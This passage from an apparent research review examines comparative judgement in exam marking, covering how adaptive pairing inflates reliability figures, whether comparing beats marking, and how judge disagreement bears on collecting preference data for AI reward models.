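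Pollitt and the project team expected savings like those in computer-adaptive testing, where choosing questions to suit each student can cut the number needed by half or more. The comparison is imperfect because adaptive tests normally use questions whose difficulty the test makers have already measured on other students, while CJ software matches a script with others whose scores are also uncertain and come from the same small set of decisions.

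### How adaptive pairing inflates SSR

Errors in the early scores can grow in the following way:

1. After a few rounds, some scripts have high scores partly because they were lucky.
2. The software takes those scores at face value and matches high scorers with other high scorers.
3. One of them has to win. The model counts this as a victory over a strong script, so the winner's score rises further. The same process pushes unlucky scripts down at the other end.
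4. A lucky script now seldom meets an average one. With random pairs it would soon lose to some of them, and its score would fall back.
5. The scores spread out, but the standard errors don't grow to match, because the model counts close comparisons as highly informative.

In the earlier example, SSR was 0.75. If adaptive pairing inflated the variance of the scores from 2.0 to 5.0 and left the error at 0.5, SSR would rise to 0.90 even if the ranking had not improved.

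The effect appears even with four scripts. Suppose the scripts are identical, judges toss a coin to decide each comparison, and each script appears twice. If the two winners from the first round always meet in the second, the fitted scores have an average variance of 1.44, using the common ε-adjustment of 0.3. If the software picks the second-round pairs at random, without repeating a pair, the average is 1.16. Both figures should be zero, since the scripts are identical, but matching winners with winners inflates the variance more.

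Hamilton and Tawn explain that the fitting method gives the same scores for the same list of pairs and winners, however the software chose the pairs. Adaptive pairing causes problems before the fitting, because it raises the chance of a list that produces extreme scores.

In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated adaptive pairing and obtained SSR values above 0.8 from random data. The true reliability of such a ranking is zero, but a school would read 0.8 as a good result. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* reports a similar simulation with randomly chosen pairs and equally good scripts. In that simulation, SSR stopped overstating reliability after at most about 40 appearances per script, and often much sooner.

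Real sessions show the same tendency. Among sessions with fewer than 52 appearances per script, Kinnear and colleagues found an average SSR of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the inflation exactly.

### The test with GCSE essays

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations did not resemble real judging, so Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello ran adaptive and non-adaptive sessions on the same 150 essays from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. They first reported the results at a conference, in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017).

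Eighteen examiners judged the essays with adaptive pairing, and 16 others judged them in random pairs. Each essay appeared about 14 times in the adaptive session and 13 times in the random one. The adaptive group also compared almost every possible pair from a subset of 20 essays. Because nearly every pair was included, adaptive pairing could not stretch the scale for this subset, so the researchers could use it to estimate how much the main scale had stretched.

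The adaptive session had an SSR of 0.97, the same figure that Whitehouse and Pollitt had reported for their geography essays. After correction for the stretching, it fell to 0.84. The session with random pairs had an SSR of 0.72. (The conference version gave 0.82 and 0.70 for the last two figures.)

The 0.97 came from the wide spread of the scores in the adaptive session. Their standard deviation was 4.65 logits, compared with 1.77 in the random session. An essay one standard deviation above the average should beat an average essay 99% of the time on the adaptive scale and 85% of the time on the random one. The published figures imply a mean squared error of roughly 0.65 in the adaptive session and 0.9 in the random one. That difference is modest, but the variance of the scores was about seven times as large in the adaptive session.

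Hamilton and Tawn point out another warning sign. SSR was higher for the adaptive session alone than for all the decisions combined, even though the combined data had more than twice as many judgments per essay. More data should normally make a ranking more reliable.

Adaptive pairing may still have helped a little, since 0.84 is above 0.72. But different examiners judged the two sessions, so the pairing method may not explain the whole gap. Vitello and Bramley also compared the scores with the principal examiner's mark for the same essay and with the mark for a different essay. The scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with both, so the higher reliability figure came with no visible gain in validity. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, later reused the essays to compare CJ with marking.

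In response to the criticism, Digital Assess, which runs a leading adaptive CJ platform, made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking stopped work on its own adaptive system.

### Correcting the stretched scores

Hamilton and Tawn think giving up adaptive pairing wastes its efficiency, and better estimation could remove most of the distortion. They refitted the GCSE decisions with several penalties that statisticians use to keep scores finite. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in logits.

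| Penalty | Adaptive session | All sessions combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 1.52 |
| ε-adjustment (the usual choice) | 3.76 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary average script | 2.59 | 1.43 |
| Fraction of a win over every other script | 1.91 | 1.34 |
| The same penalty with a stronger setting | 1.43 | 1.24 |

The choice of penalty makes little difference with enough data, but in the adaptive session it changes the spread by a factor of three. The usual ε-adjustment does badly because it depends on the share of comparisons a script has won. Adaptive pairing matches strong scripts with other strong scripts, so many of them win only slightly more than half their comparisons and receive almost no correction. The penalty in the last two rows depends on the script's predicted chance against every other script, including those it was never compared with, so a script with an inflated score receives a large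 correction. But a setting strong enough for the adaptive session squeezed the scores too much in the random one, and Hamilton and Tawn found no setting that suited both.

They prefer a method based on the bootstrap, a general technique for estimating error by simulation. The analyst fits the scores once, treats them as true and simulates the entire session many times. In each simulation, the pairing algorithm starts from the original first round and then uses the simulated results to choose each later round's pairs. If a script with a fitted score of 3.0 averages 3.6 in the simulations, the procedure has exaggerated its score by 0.6, so the analyst subtracts 0.6 to get 2.4.

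Hamilton and Tawn tested this on simulated Swiss tournaments with 100 scripts and 20 rounds. Forty simulations per session were enough to bring the bias close to zero, regardless of the initial penalty. The simulations also gave a range of uncertainty for each score. However, the method requires the exact rules of the pairing algorithm, which they could not get for the GCSE study, so they could not apply it there. The simulated judges also follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the method can't correct errors caused by real judges departing from that model.

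### Bayesian pair selection

In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) try to choose better pairs and measure uncertainty at the same time. Their model gives each script a probability distribution over possible scores. It also pulls scores towards the average when there is little evidence, which limits extreme estimates from a few lucky wins.

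Before each comparison, the software works out how either result would affect the ranking and chooses the pair with the greatest expected benefit. The researchers tried different definitions of benefit, such as how much the ranking would change or how clearly the scripts would separate. The chosen pair may differ from the one whose result is hardest to predict. Suppose A and B are clearly the two best scripts, but nobody knows which is better. C is middling, and E has lost every comparison. If no judge has compared C with E, a crude rule might treat that pair as highly uncertain, although C would almost certainly win. Comparing A with B would improve the ranking more.

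In simulations, the new model generally recovered the true ranking better than an earlier Bayesian method. When judgments contained low or moderate noise, the simpler rule of picking the least predictable pair worked best. A more elaborate rule, designed to separate the scripts, did better only at the highest noise levels. At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking.

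Jayasinghe and colleagues also prove that their model's scores converge on the true ones under adaptive pairing, provided the software chooses some pairs at random. The proof guarantees accuracy only in the long run, so it doesn't show how accurate the scores are after 20 appearances.

Posterior separation reliability, the proposed replacement for SSR, compares the spread of the estimated scores with the uncertainty that remains about them. It rose as the simulated rankings became more accurate. But it comes from the same model and the same decisions as the ranking, so it may be wrong if real judges behave differently from simulated ones. One of the selection rules also chooses pairs that should increase the separation between scripts, so a high figure under that rule would be weak evidence of reliability.

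### Checking preference data with actively chosen pairs

AI developers sometimes choose pairs in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of video clips on which the models' predictions differed most. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning.

The evidence that adaptive pairing inflates reliability comes from education, where the statistical model estimates a separate score for each script. It applies most directly when a developer ranks a fixed set of answers or AI systems. A reward model estimates all its scores from shared parameters, so the inflation may be larger or smaller. But wherever early judgments decide which pairs people see next, luck in those judgments can shape the later data, and a reliability figure calculated from those data may not show it.

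Actively chosen pairs can also make a dataset look worse than it is. If the algorithm favours closely matched pairs, people will disagree about them more often than about ordinary pairs, and a reward model will predict people's choices less accurately. The agreement rate and the model's accuracy on these pairs are therefore poor guides to the results on typical pairs.

A developer can avoid both problems by reserving some of the budget for randomly chosen pairs and keeping those judgments out of training. The developer can then test the scores directly against them. If the model gives the higher-scored item in each pair an average 90% chance of winning, but people choose it only 75% of the time, the model is overconfident and its scores are too far apart.

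The alternative is to ask a separate group of judges to compare the same items in random pairs, fit a new set of scores and correlate the two sets. Splitting the original judges in half is a weaker check, because each half saw pairs chosen partly on the basis of the other half's decisions. A separate group costs more than a reserve of random pairs, but it also shows whether the ranking depends on who the judges were.

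## Whether comparing is better than marking, or pooling does the work

CJ replaces marks with comparisons, but it also uses a panel of judges, whereas most exam scripts have only one marker. Supporters of CJ usually attribute its benefits to the comparing. If they are right, AI developers get most of the benefit by asking one person which of two answers is better, but if it comes mainly from pooling, they will get little of it that way.

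### The claim that people judge better by comparing

The claim that comparing is better than marking goes back to Thurstone. The psychologist Donald Laming later went further and argued that every judgment is a comparison, according to the summary in *Rank ordering versus marking*, a study by Holmes, Black and Morin for the English exam regulator Ofqual. Pollitt uses the same idea to argue for putting two real exam scripts side by side.

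Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?*, tested whether comparing is more accurate than grading, using senior examiners in history and physics. The examiners graded both scripts in each pair, with the marks removed, and chose the better one. In history, their choices matched the original marks for 66% of the pairs, but their grades matched the original grades for only 39% of the scripts. In physics the figures were 78% and 25%.

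Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because a guesser would get half the pairs right but only one grade in six. If guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100, the history examiners scored a fairly close 32 for pairs and 26 for grades, while the physics examiners scored 56 and 10. But all of them graded without a mark scheme or example scripts, and they didn't know that every script had originally received an A, B or C. The experiment suggests that comparing beats unaided grading, but it didn't test marking with a mark scheme.

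### Artificial comparisons built from marks

Benton and Gallacher suspected that CJ was just multiple marking with a simple mark scheme and "fancy statistics". They reused the 150 GCSE essays from the test of adaptive pairing, along with the 16 examiners' comparisons of randomly paired essays. For an earlier study, 17 other examiners had each marked all 150 essays out of 40.

Benton and Gallacher had both sets of data, so they could replace every real comparison with an artificial one. If the first judge had compared essay 131 with essay 20, Benton and Gallacher looked up the first marker's marks for those two essays and counted the one with the higher mark as the winner. They settled ties at random. They matched each of the other judges with a different marker in the same way, then fitted scores to the artificial results as they had to the real ones. The artificial session had the same pairs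 and the same number of decisions as the real one, but its results came from marks instead of comparisons. Each marker's severity still cancelled out, because both marks in a pair came from the same person.

Benton and Gallacher judged the scores by correlating them with the students' coursework marks in English Language and their overall results in English Literature. They avoided reliability figures because SSR and the correlation between markers are not directly comparable. The "scaled" marks in the table are adjusted for each marker's average and spread, which removes differences in severity.

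| Source of the scores | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One raw mark | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One scaled mark | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two raw marks | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Two scaled marks | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Real comparisons | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Artificial comparisons | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| Principal examiner's mark | Unknown | 0.608 | 0.692 |
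| Mean of 17 marks | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

The real comparisons did slightly better than the artificial ones on coursework and slightly worse on English Literature. With about 128 students, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so both differences could be due to chance. Placing two essays side by side gave no visible advantage when the number of judgments and the statistics were the same.

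CJ predicted coursework better than one raw mark did, but scaling the marks closed a third of that gap, and adding a second marker closed the rest. The adaptive session with the inflated SSR of 0.97 reached only 0.512, the same as one scaled mark. Pooling had the clearest effect in the table. The 17 markers had never marked this question before, yet their average predicted both results better than the principal examiner's mark did.

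CJ and marking also seemed to reward much the same qualities. The CJ scores correlated at 0.80 with the mean of the 17 marks, close to the maximum of about 0.85 expected from the CJ scores' reliability of 0.72. Essay length was related to the scores in a similar way under both methods.

This was one study of one writing task. The CJ judges were experienced markers of this exam paper, so they may have applied its mark scheme from memory. People without that training might gain more from comparing. The two groups of examiners were also different, although the CJ judges' greater experience should have helped the real comparisons.

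Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, ran a similar test on 20 sets of data from English, geography, sociology and mathematics exams. Gill took individual comparisons, before any pooling, and checked whether the examiner's choice or the original marks better predicted which student had done better on other papers. The marks were the better predictor in 16 of the 20 sets. In one set from GCSE English Language, the correlation was 0.66 for decisions based on marks and 0.57 for direct comparisons. Three of the four exceptions came from the same geography paper.

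Several of the 20 sets came from the same judging exercise, so they are not independent tests. The other papers also had mark schemes, which may favour marks as a predictor if CJ rewards different skills. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single comparison is a better judgment than a mark. Gill suggests that the earlier experiment had a different result because its examiners graded from memory, while a mark scheme gives markers something fixed to compare a script with.

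Holmes and colleagues tested comparison without pooling in another way. Each examiner ranked 60 answers to an AS-level history question, using six or seven example answers as reference points. Individual examiners' rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 with the principal examiner's ranking, compared with 0.57 for examiners who marked the answers in the usual way. The difference was not statistically significant.

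### Where comparing does seem to help

The evidence for comparing is stronger when the judges are not trained examiners. Henkel and Hills (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets*, hired people through an online platform to judge answers to reading comprehension questions. One group judged whether a single answer was correct. The other group chose the more correct of two answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect. Accuracy was 73% in the first group and 86% in the second. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 in the first group and 0.80 in the second. In a second experiment, people judged how expressively children read aloud, and comparing raised agreement from 0.70 to 0.78.

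Part of the gain in accuracy came from seeing a second answer. Someone who saw both answers could choose correctly by recognising either the right one or the wrong one. Under Thurstone's simplest model, a person who classifies 73% of single answers correctly, and is neither too strict nor too lenient, should choose correctly from 81% of such pairs without judging each answer any better. That leaves about 5 of the 13 percentage points unexplained. Comparing may account for them because it removes differences in strictness, but differences between the groups may also account for them, since Henkel and Hills did not assign people fully at random.

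A study of art experts matches the two methods more closely. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting and gave each a set of 50 paintings. Five experts judged each set on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They rated every painting from 1 to 5, rested for two days, then compared 612 pairs from the same set.

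The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But each expert's ranking from comparisons pooled about 24 decisions per painting, while the ranking from ratings used only one rating per painting. Zhao and colleagues therefore also turned the ratings into artificial comparisons, much as Benton and Gallacher had done with marks, and measured agreement pair by pair. Agreement beyond chance was 0.373 for real comparisons and 0.306 for those built from ratings.

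So a modest advantage remained. Some of it may come from the coarse rating scale, since two paintings that both score 4 become a tie even if the expert prefers one. The experts had also seen all the paintings before they began comparing. But the experts used the rating scale differently, a problem that comparison avoids. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

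Ratings also supplied the fixed reference point that scores from comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues picked paintings whose ratings the experts mostly agreed on and used them as anchors to convert the pairwise results to the 1–5 scale. Two methods of fitting the scores gave nearly identical results with the anchors. Without them, the paintings still ranked in much the same order under both methods, but the scores differed more.

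### The cost in judges' time

In the GCSE study, CJ took slightly more time per essay than triple marking, and its scores predicted coursework about as well as double marking. The software recorded an average of 3.5 minutes per comparison, or 1.75 minutes for each essay in the pair. Benton and Gallacher used a questionnaire to estimate, roughly, that marking takes about 7 minutes per essay. Each CJ judgment was therefore about four times as fast, but each essay needed 13.4 of them, for a total of 23.5 minutes.

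Holmes and colleagues got a more favourable result for CJ when they tested how few comparisons would be enough. Using all the data, they found that marking, ranking and CJ predicted students' marks on another history paper about equally well, with average correlations of 0.56 to 0.58. They then discarded comparisons at random. For one question, about 4.2 judgments per answer predicted these marks as well as a single marker did, and 5.0 did as well as two markers. At 2.5 minutes per judgment, that is 10.5 and 12.5 minutes per answer. If marking takes about 15 minutes, CJ takes slightly less time than single marking and less than half as much as double marking.

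The 15-minute figure is the weak point, because the researchers didn't time the marking. They assumed it took about as long as ranking, and they took the ranking time from examiners' own estimates. With so few judgments, the Bradley-Terry model was also close to being unable to produce stable scores, so a real exam would need extra judgments as a safety margin. Even so, the study shows that CJ doesn't always take the 23.5 minutes it took in Benton and Gallacher's session.

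Studies of other material are also inconclusive. McMahon and Jones found CJ notably slower than marking for school students' work on a chemistry experiment. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a few people took 14 seconds to compare abstract paintings for beauty and 25 seconds to rate them, but comparing raised agreement for some people and lowered it for others. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), which had eight participants, comparing gave better agreement but no significant time saving, partly because participants had twice as much to read.

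Comparisons took about 108 of the 115 hours that experts spent on the Chinese paintings. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's, while a ranking from three experts' pooled ratings reached 0.910 in about a fifth of the time. These correlations aren't quite comparable, because Zhao and colleagues checked each method against its own full panel, and the three raters made up more than half of the rating panel. Still, the result suggests that someone with a fixed budget should consider quick ratings from several experts before paying for hundreds of comparisons.

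Exam researchers are exploring the same idea. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) describes "levels-only" marking, in which a marker chooses a broad level for each criterion instead of an exact mark. The aim is to save enough time for several people to mark each essay.

### What this means for collecting preference data

In a CJ session, one bad decision does little harm because the script appears in perhaps 19 other comparisons, mostly with different judges. A developer who collects one judgment on each pair of AI answers and never uses those answers again copies CJ's format without the pooling that made it reliable. If one answer leads by one logit, a single judge will pick the wrong one 27% of the time, while a majority vote of five independent judges would be wrong about 12% of the time.

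CJ panels pool judgments by comparing each script with many others, and seldom judge the same pair five times. A developer could do the same by collecting several answers to a prompt and dividing the comparisons among different people. A full ranking from one person would not achieve this, because every pair in it reflects that person's taste.

Training reward models on ratings is a reasonable alternative. The GCSE results suggest that developers should collect more than one rating per answer and adjust for each rater's average and spread. The adjustment works only if raters receive similar mixes of answers. If one rater happened to get the worst answers, it would wrongly raise their scores, as if the rater had been harsh.

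A developer can also use comparisons to check the ratings. *DISRQAD* (2026), a dataset for judging the quality of digitally enlarged images, began with a pilot on 50 images with at least 20 judgments per pair. It used the results to choose between two rating methods, then collected at least 13 ratings for every image in the full dataset. Both stages pooled many people's judgments.

A reward model pools judgments across prompts, which can average out random slips. But when only one person has judged a pair, the developer can't tell whether an unexpected choice was a slip, a close call or the result of a different standard. To find out, the developer has to ask other people to judge the same pair.

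## When experts disagree: error, close calls and different standards

Suppose ten teachers compare essays A and B, and six choose A. The other four may have chosen B for different reasons. One may have made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong essay or missing a page. Another may have found the essays almost equal and could easily have chosen A. The remaining two may care more about argument than style, and would choose B every time.

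When experts disagree because some of them made mistakes, collecting more judgments can let the majority outvote the errors. Disagreement over close calls does little harm, because either order is nearly right. But if experts hold different standards, more judgments only measure the split more precisely, and the result still depends on who is on the panel.

### What a 60–40 split can mean

If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead by the logarithm of 0.6 / 0.4, which is 0.41 logits. Imagine two panels of 100 judges that both produce this result. On one panel, every judge is unsure and has a 60% chance of choosing A. On the other, 60 judges are certain that A is better and 40 are certain that B is. The fitted gap is 0.41 either way, but the unsure judges would have little objection to ranking A first, while 40 judges on the divided panel would consider it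 a clear mistake.

Experts can split 60–40 on a pair of answers because every judge is unsure and picks the first answer 60% of the time, or because 60% of judges firmly prefer the first answer and the rest firmly prefer the second. Agreement between judges can't separate these cases, since two judges picked at random agree 52% of the time in both (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Separating them requires showing the same judges the same pair again, after they have forgotten the first viewing. Unsure judges will repeat their earlier choice 52% of the time, while certain judges will always repeat it.

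Patterns across pairs also help explain why experts disagree. A teacher who values strong argument will tend to choose the better-argued essay in other pairs too, whereas an unsure teacher's choices will show no such pattern. Both checks require a record of who made each decision, so they are impossible with a dataset that keeps only vote totals.

Slips are most noticeable on easy pairs. If judges click on the wrong essay 5% of the time, an essay that should win 98% of its comparisons with another wins only 93%, and the fitted gap between them falls from 3.9 logits to 2.6. The same error rate turns a 60–40 split into 59–41, a change too small to notice.

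### How the majority's favourite can lose

Different standards can also change which item comes first. Suppose 60 of 100 judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Every judge compares every pair once and never makes a mistake.

| Pair | Judges' choices | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 42% |
| A against C | A wins 60% | A wins 78% |
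| B against C | B wins 100% | B wins 82% |

A beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40 and is the first choice of most judges. But B has more wins in total, 140 to A's 120, because all 100 judges prefer B to C. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks items by total wins, so it scores B highest at 0.62, followed by A at 0.31 and C at −0.93.

These totals match the Borda count, an old voting rule that here gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. The Borda count doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner, which is the item that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote.

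One can reasonably argue for B, because every judge ranks it first or second, while 40 rank A last. But the result depends on C, which no judge ranks first. Without C, A would lead B by 0.41 logits. The result also depends on which pairs the judges see. If the software never paired B with C, A would lead both by 0.41 logits, even though every judge's ranking stayed the same.

A reward model that could give each answer any score would learn the same ranking from these comparisons, because it minimises the same error. A developer who trains one on pooled votes is therefore using something close to the Borda count, perhaps unintentionally.

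Economists and philosophers call the study of such rules social choice. In his RLHF lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem, which proves that no voting rule can satisfy a few basic fairness conditions at once. The example above violates one of these conditions, that the order of A and B should not depend on how people rank C. In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer, Lambert and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide how AI developers combine diverse feedback, including whose preferences count.

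Lambert also makes a more basic objection, to the usual justification for giving each outcome a single number. That justification is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which assumes that preferences are complete, consistent and stable in certain ways. Lambert argues that almost none of these assumptions hold in RLHF, because people's preferences drift, depend on how the question is framed and involve several qualities at once. Social choice theory can make the choice of voting rule explicit, but it can't make people's preferences stable.

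### How CJ finds unusual judges

CJ software compares each judge's decisions with the pooled scores. The usual statistic is called infit, and researchers say that a judge with a high value "misfits". No More Marking's *Judge Infit* describes it as a weighted average of the judge's squared residuals. In the standard Rasch version,

infit = sum of squared residuals / sum of p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that a given script in the pair wins. The bottom line is the total that the model expects from a judge who follows the pooled scores with a normal amount of inconsistency, so a typical judge has an infit of about 1.

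Suppose a judge makes 20 decisions, and in each pair the favourite has an 80% chance of winning. A judge who picks the favourite 16 times, as the model predicts, has an infit of 1.00. One who picks it only 12 times has an infit of 1.75, and one who picks it every time has an infit of 0.25.

No More Marking's data suggest that a judge who has made more than 20 decisions is inconsistent with the other judges if their infit is above 1.74 in primary schools or 1.29 in secondary schools. Primary sessions have shorter texts and more judges. When a judge has made fewer decisions, one mistake can raise their infit sharply, so the primary threshold rises to 2.18. In its national assessments, the company excludes a judge from moderation if their infit is more than two standard deviations above that of the other judges in their school's session.

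A high infit doesn't mean the judge is wrong. No More Marking suggests checking whether the judge was rushing or made a few mistakes, and notes that some judges simply have a different view of good writing. Jones and Davies recommend removing the judge's decisions, refitting the scores and correlating them with the originals to see whether the judge made any real difference to them. RM Compare's *Judge Misfit*, guidance from another CJ platform, adds that if several judges misfit in similar ways, the instructions may be unclear, and advises improving them before discounting anyone.

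Infit works best for spotting a lone dissenter, because it measures how far a judge's choices are from the panel's. On pairs where two camps always disagree, the minority's infit is 9 if the camps split 90–10, but only 1.5 if they split 60–40. With an even split, the model predicts 50% for every such pair and every judge's infit on those pairs is exactly 1, so infit doesn't flag the disagreement when the panel is most divided.

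In *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement*, Gray, Lindsay and colleagues (2026) argue that standard comparative judgement hides this kind of disagreement. Their method estimates agreement separately for each pair, so a chief assessor can find the contentious pairs and settle them. An even split may still reflect either a close call or different standards, but the chief assessor can read the two scripts and ask the judges for their reasons.

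### How different expert judges are

In one study, *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores* (2022), researchers did ask judges for their reasons. The 64 judges were student teachers, teachers, teacher trainers and examiners. They made 2,599 comparisons of argumentative essays by Dutch-speaking students and briefly explained almost all of them. The researchers coded each explanation for the qualities it mentioned, then looked for groups of judges who tended to mention similar qualities.

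They found four types of judge: one mentioned few qualities, one mentioned many, one paid particular attention to sources, and one to language. But every type focused mainly on argument and organisation, each of which appeared in more than half of the explanations, and a judge's type only partly explained which qualities they mentioned. The judges seemed to share a set of standards but weight them differently, which is a milder problem than a split into two opposed camps.

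The researchers conclude that comparative judgement (CJ) reduces differences between judges, but their evidence is limited because nobody in the study marked the essays conventionally to provide a baseline. The reasons judges give may differ from what actually swayed them, and can also depend on the pair. In earlier work the researchers cite, judges mentioned spelling and sentence structure more often when comparing weak texts, and the sense of audience more often when comparing strong ones.

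SSR for the three essay topics ranged from 0.73 to 0.89, which the researchers took as a sign that the judges were consistent. But the warning in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* about judges with different standards applies here, because SSR treats every decision as independent evidence, regardless of who made it. If one teacher makes 100 decisions, the same preference for style may affect all of them, so they are weaker evidence of what another panel would decide than one decision from each of 100 teachers.

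If 60% of all English teachers favour style and 40% favour argument, and a school recruits ten at random, there is a 17% chance that most of the ten favour argument and a 20% chance of an even split. More comparisons by the same ten teachers would raise SSR towards 1, but only recruiting more teachers would change these odds. Split-halves reliability gives a better warning than SSR because the two halves contain different people.

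### How often annotators agree

People who judge AI answers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Experts also disagree. Zhao and colleagues' specialists in Chinese painting agreed on roughly 69% of pairs, an estimate that assumes chance agreement is 50%.

These rates limit how well any reward model can appear to perform. If two annotators agree 73% of the time, a perfect model of the panel's majority would match one annotator's choice between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few very contentious pairs or spread evenly.

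*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's work on chatbots with invented personalities, shows the effect. The researchers asked three annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies, then trained reward models on three versions of the data and tested each in two ways. The table shows the results for models that score one reply at a time.

| Training data | Accuracy against one random annotator | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
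|---|---|---|
| None of these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three annotators' choices | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random annotator's choice per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

If the models performed at chance on the split pairs, these figures imply that the annotators were unanimous on about half of all pairs and that any two annotators agreed on about two-thirds.

### Training on unanimous pairs, majorities or vote shares

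The simplest way to handle disagreement is to discard every pair on which annotators disagree. In Meta's experiment, this made almost no difference. Models trained on one annotator's choice per pair, picked at random, did just as well on unanimous test pairs as models trained only on unanimous pairs, presumably because slips and personal tastes averaged out across many pairs.

Unanimity mattered much more for testing. Training seemed to achieve almost nothing when the model was tested against one random annotator's judgments, but the gain was about four percentage points on the unanimous pairs. A developer with a limited budget could therefore collect single judgments for training and save repeated judgments for the test set. But a unanimous test set contains no contested pairs, so it can't show how the model handles them. Nie and colleagues also warn that engagement is subjective, and that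 tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

Many developers keep the contested pairs but use only the majority's choice, so a 3–2 vote counts the same as a 5–0 vote. During training, the model can always reduce its error on a contested pair by moving the two scores further apart. Only its other training data and the constraints of its design limit the gap.

A soft label records the share of votes instead. If a share c of judges chose the first answer, and the model gives that answer a probability q of winning, the error for the pair is

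−[c × log(q) + (1 − c) × log(1 − q)]

This error is smallest when q equals c, so a 3–2 vote pulls the gap towards 0.41 logits. Training on every individual vote has the same effect, because the same formula gives the average error over three votes for A and two for B. The row for all three annotators in Meta's table is therefore already a test of soft labels, which did no better there than a single random choice.

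*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares soft labels with majority votes on four datasets in which annotators or AI judges often disagreed. Neither method was consistently more accurate. With a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, majority votes scored higher on one benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%) and lower on another (57.1% against 59.3%). On HelpSteer3, soft labels scored slightly higher on both. Majority votes also tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

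Reward models trained on soft labels and on majority votes did about equally well at picking the best of several finished answers, but they differed more when the researchers used them to train a policy. When a policy trained against the majority-vote model, the quality of its answers soon fell. The researchers ran this test on only one of the four datasets and measured quality with a stronger reward model, not with people. Exaggerated gaps between scores are a plausible cause of the decline, since they reward the policy for a small or disputed improvement as if it were a large one.

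Soft labels record what share of the experts preferred each response, but not why the experts split. A panel that is unsure about a close call and a panel that is divided over standards can both produce a label of 0.6.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

Another approach weights judges by their reliability. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model that estimates each judge's reliability along with the scores, then reduces the influence of unreliable judges or removes them. This model gave more robust rankings than ordinary Bradley-Terry models, even with noisy or crowdsourced judges.

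Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow the weight to be negative. In their model, the chance that judge k prefers the first of two items is

1 / (1 + exp(−αk × (R1 − R2)))

where R1 and R2 are the items' rewards and αk is the judge's trust value. If the first item leads by one logit, a judge with a trust value of 1 chooses it 73% of the time. A judge with a value of 0 clicks at random, so the model ignores them. One with a value of −1 chooses it only 27% of the time, and the model treats that judge's preference for an item as evidence against it.

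The training algorithm learns the rewards and the trust values together. It raises a judge's trust value when their choices agree with the current rewards and lowers it when they don't. The judges don't have to see the same pairs, which makes the judgments less expensive to collect. But the data fit equally well if every reward and every trust value changes sign, so the choices alone don't determine which side is right. To settle this, the algorithm assumes that reliable judges outnumber hostile ones.

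When that was true, the method found the right direction in about 99% of synthetic tests. It also trained good policies on four simulated control tasks from data that included deliberately reversed choices, while a method that gave everyone's choices equal weight failed.

Those judges were simulated, and some were deliberately wrong. Real experts who hold a minority view are harder to handle. On the divided panel, 40 judges sincerely and consistently prefer B to A. If the panel's other pairs showed the same division, the model would learn negative trust values for those 40 judges and count their votes for B as support for A. Weighting judges this way is suitable for dealing with slips, spam and sabotage, but it can misrepresent people who hold a different standard.

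### Predicting how much an answer divides people

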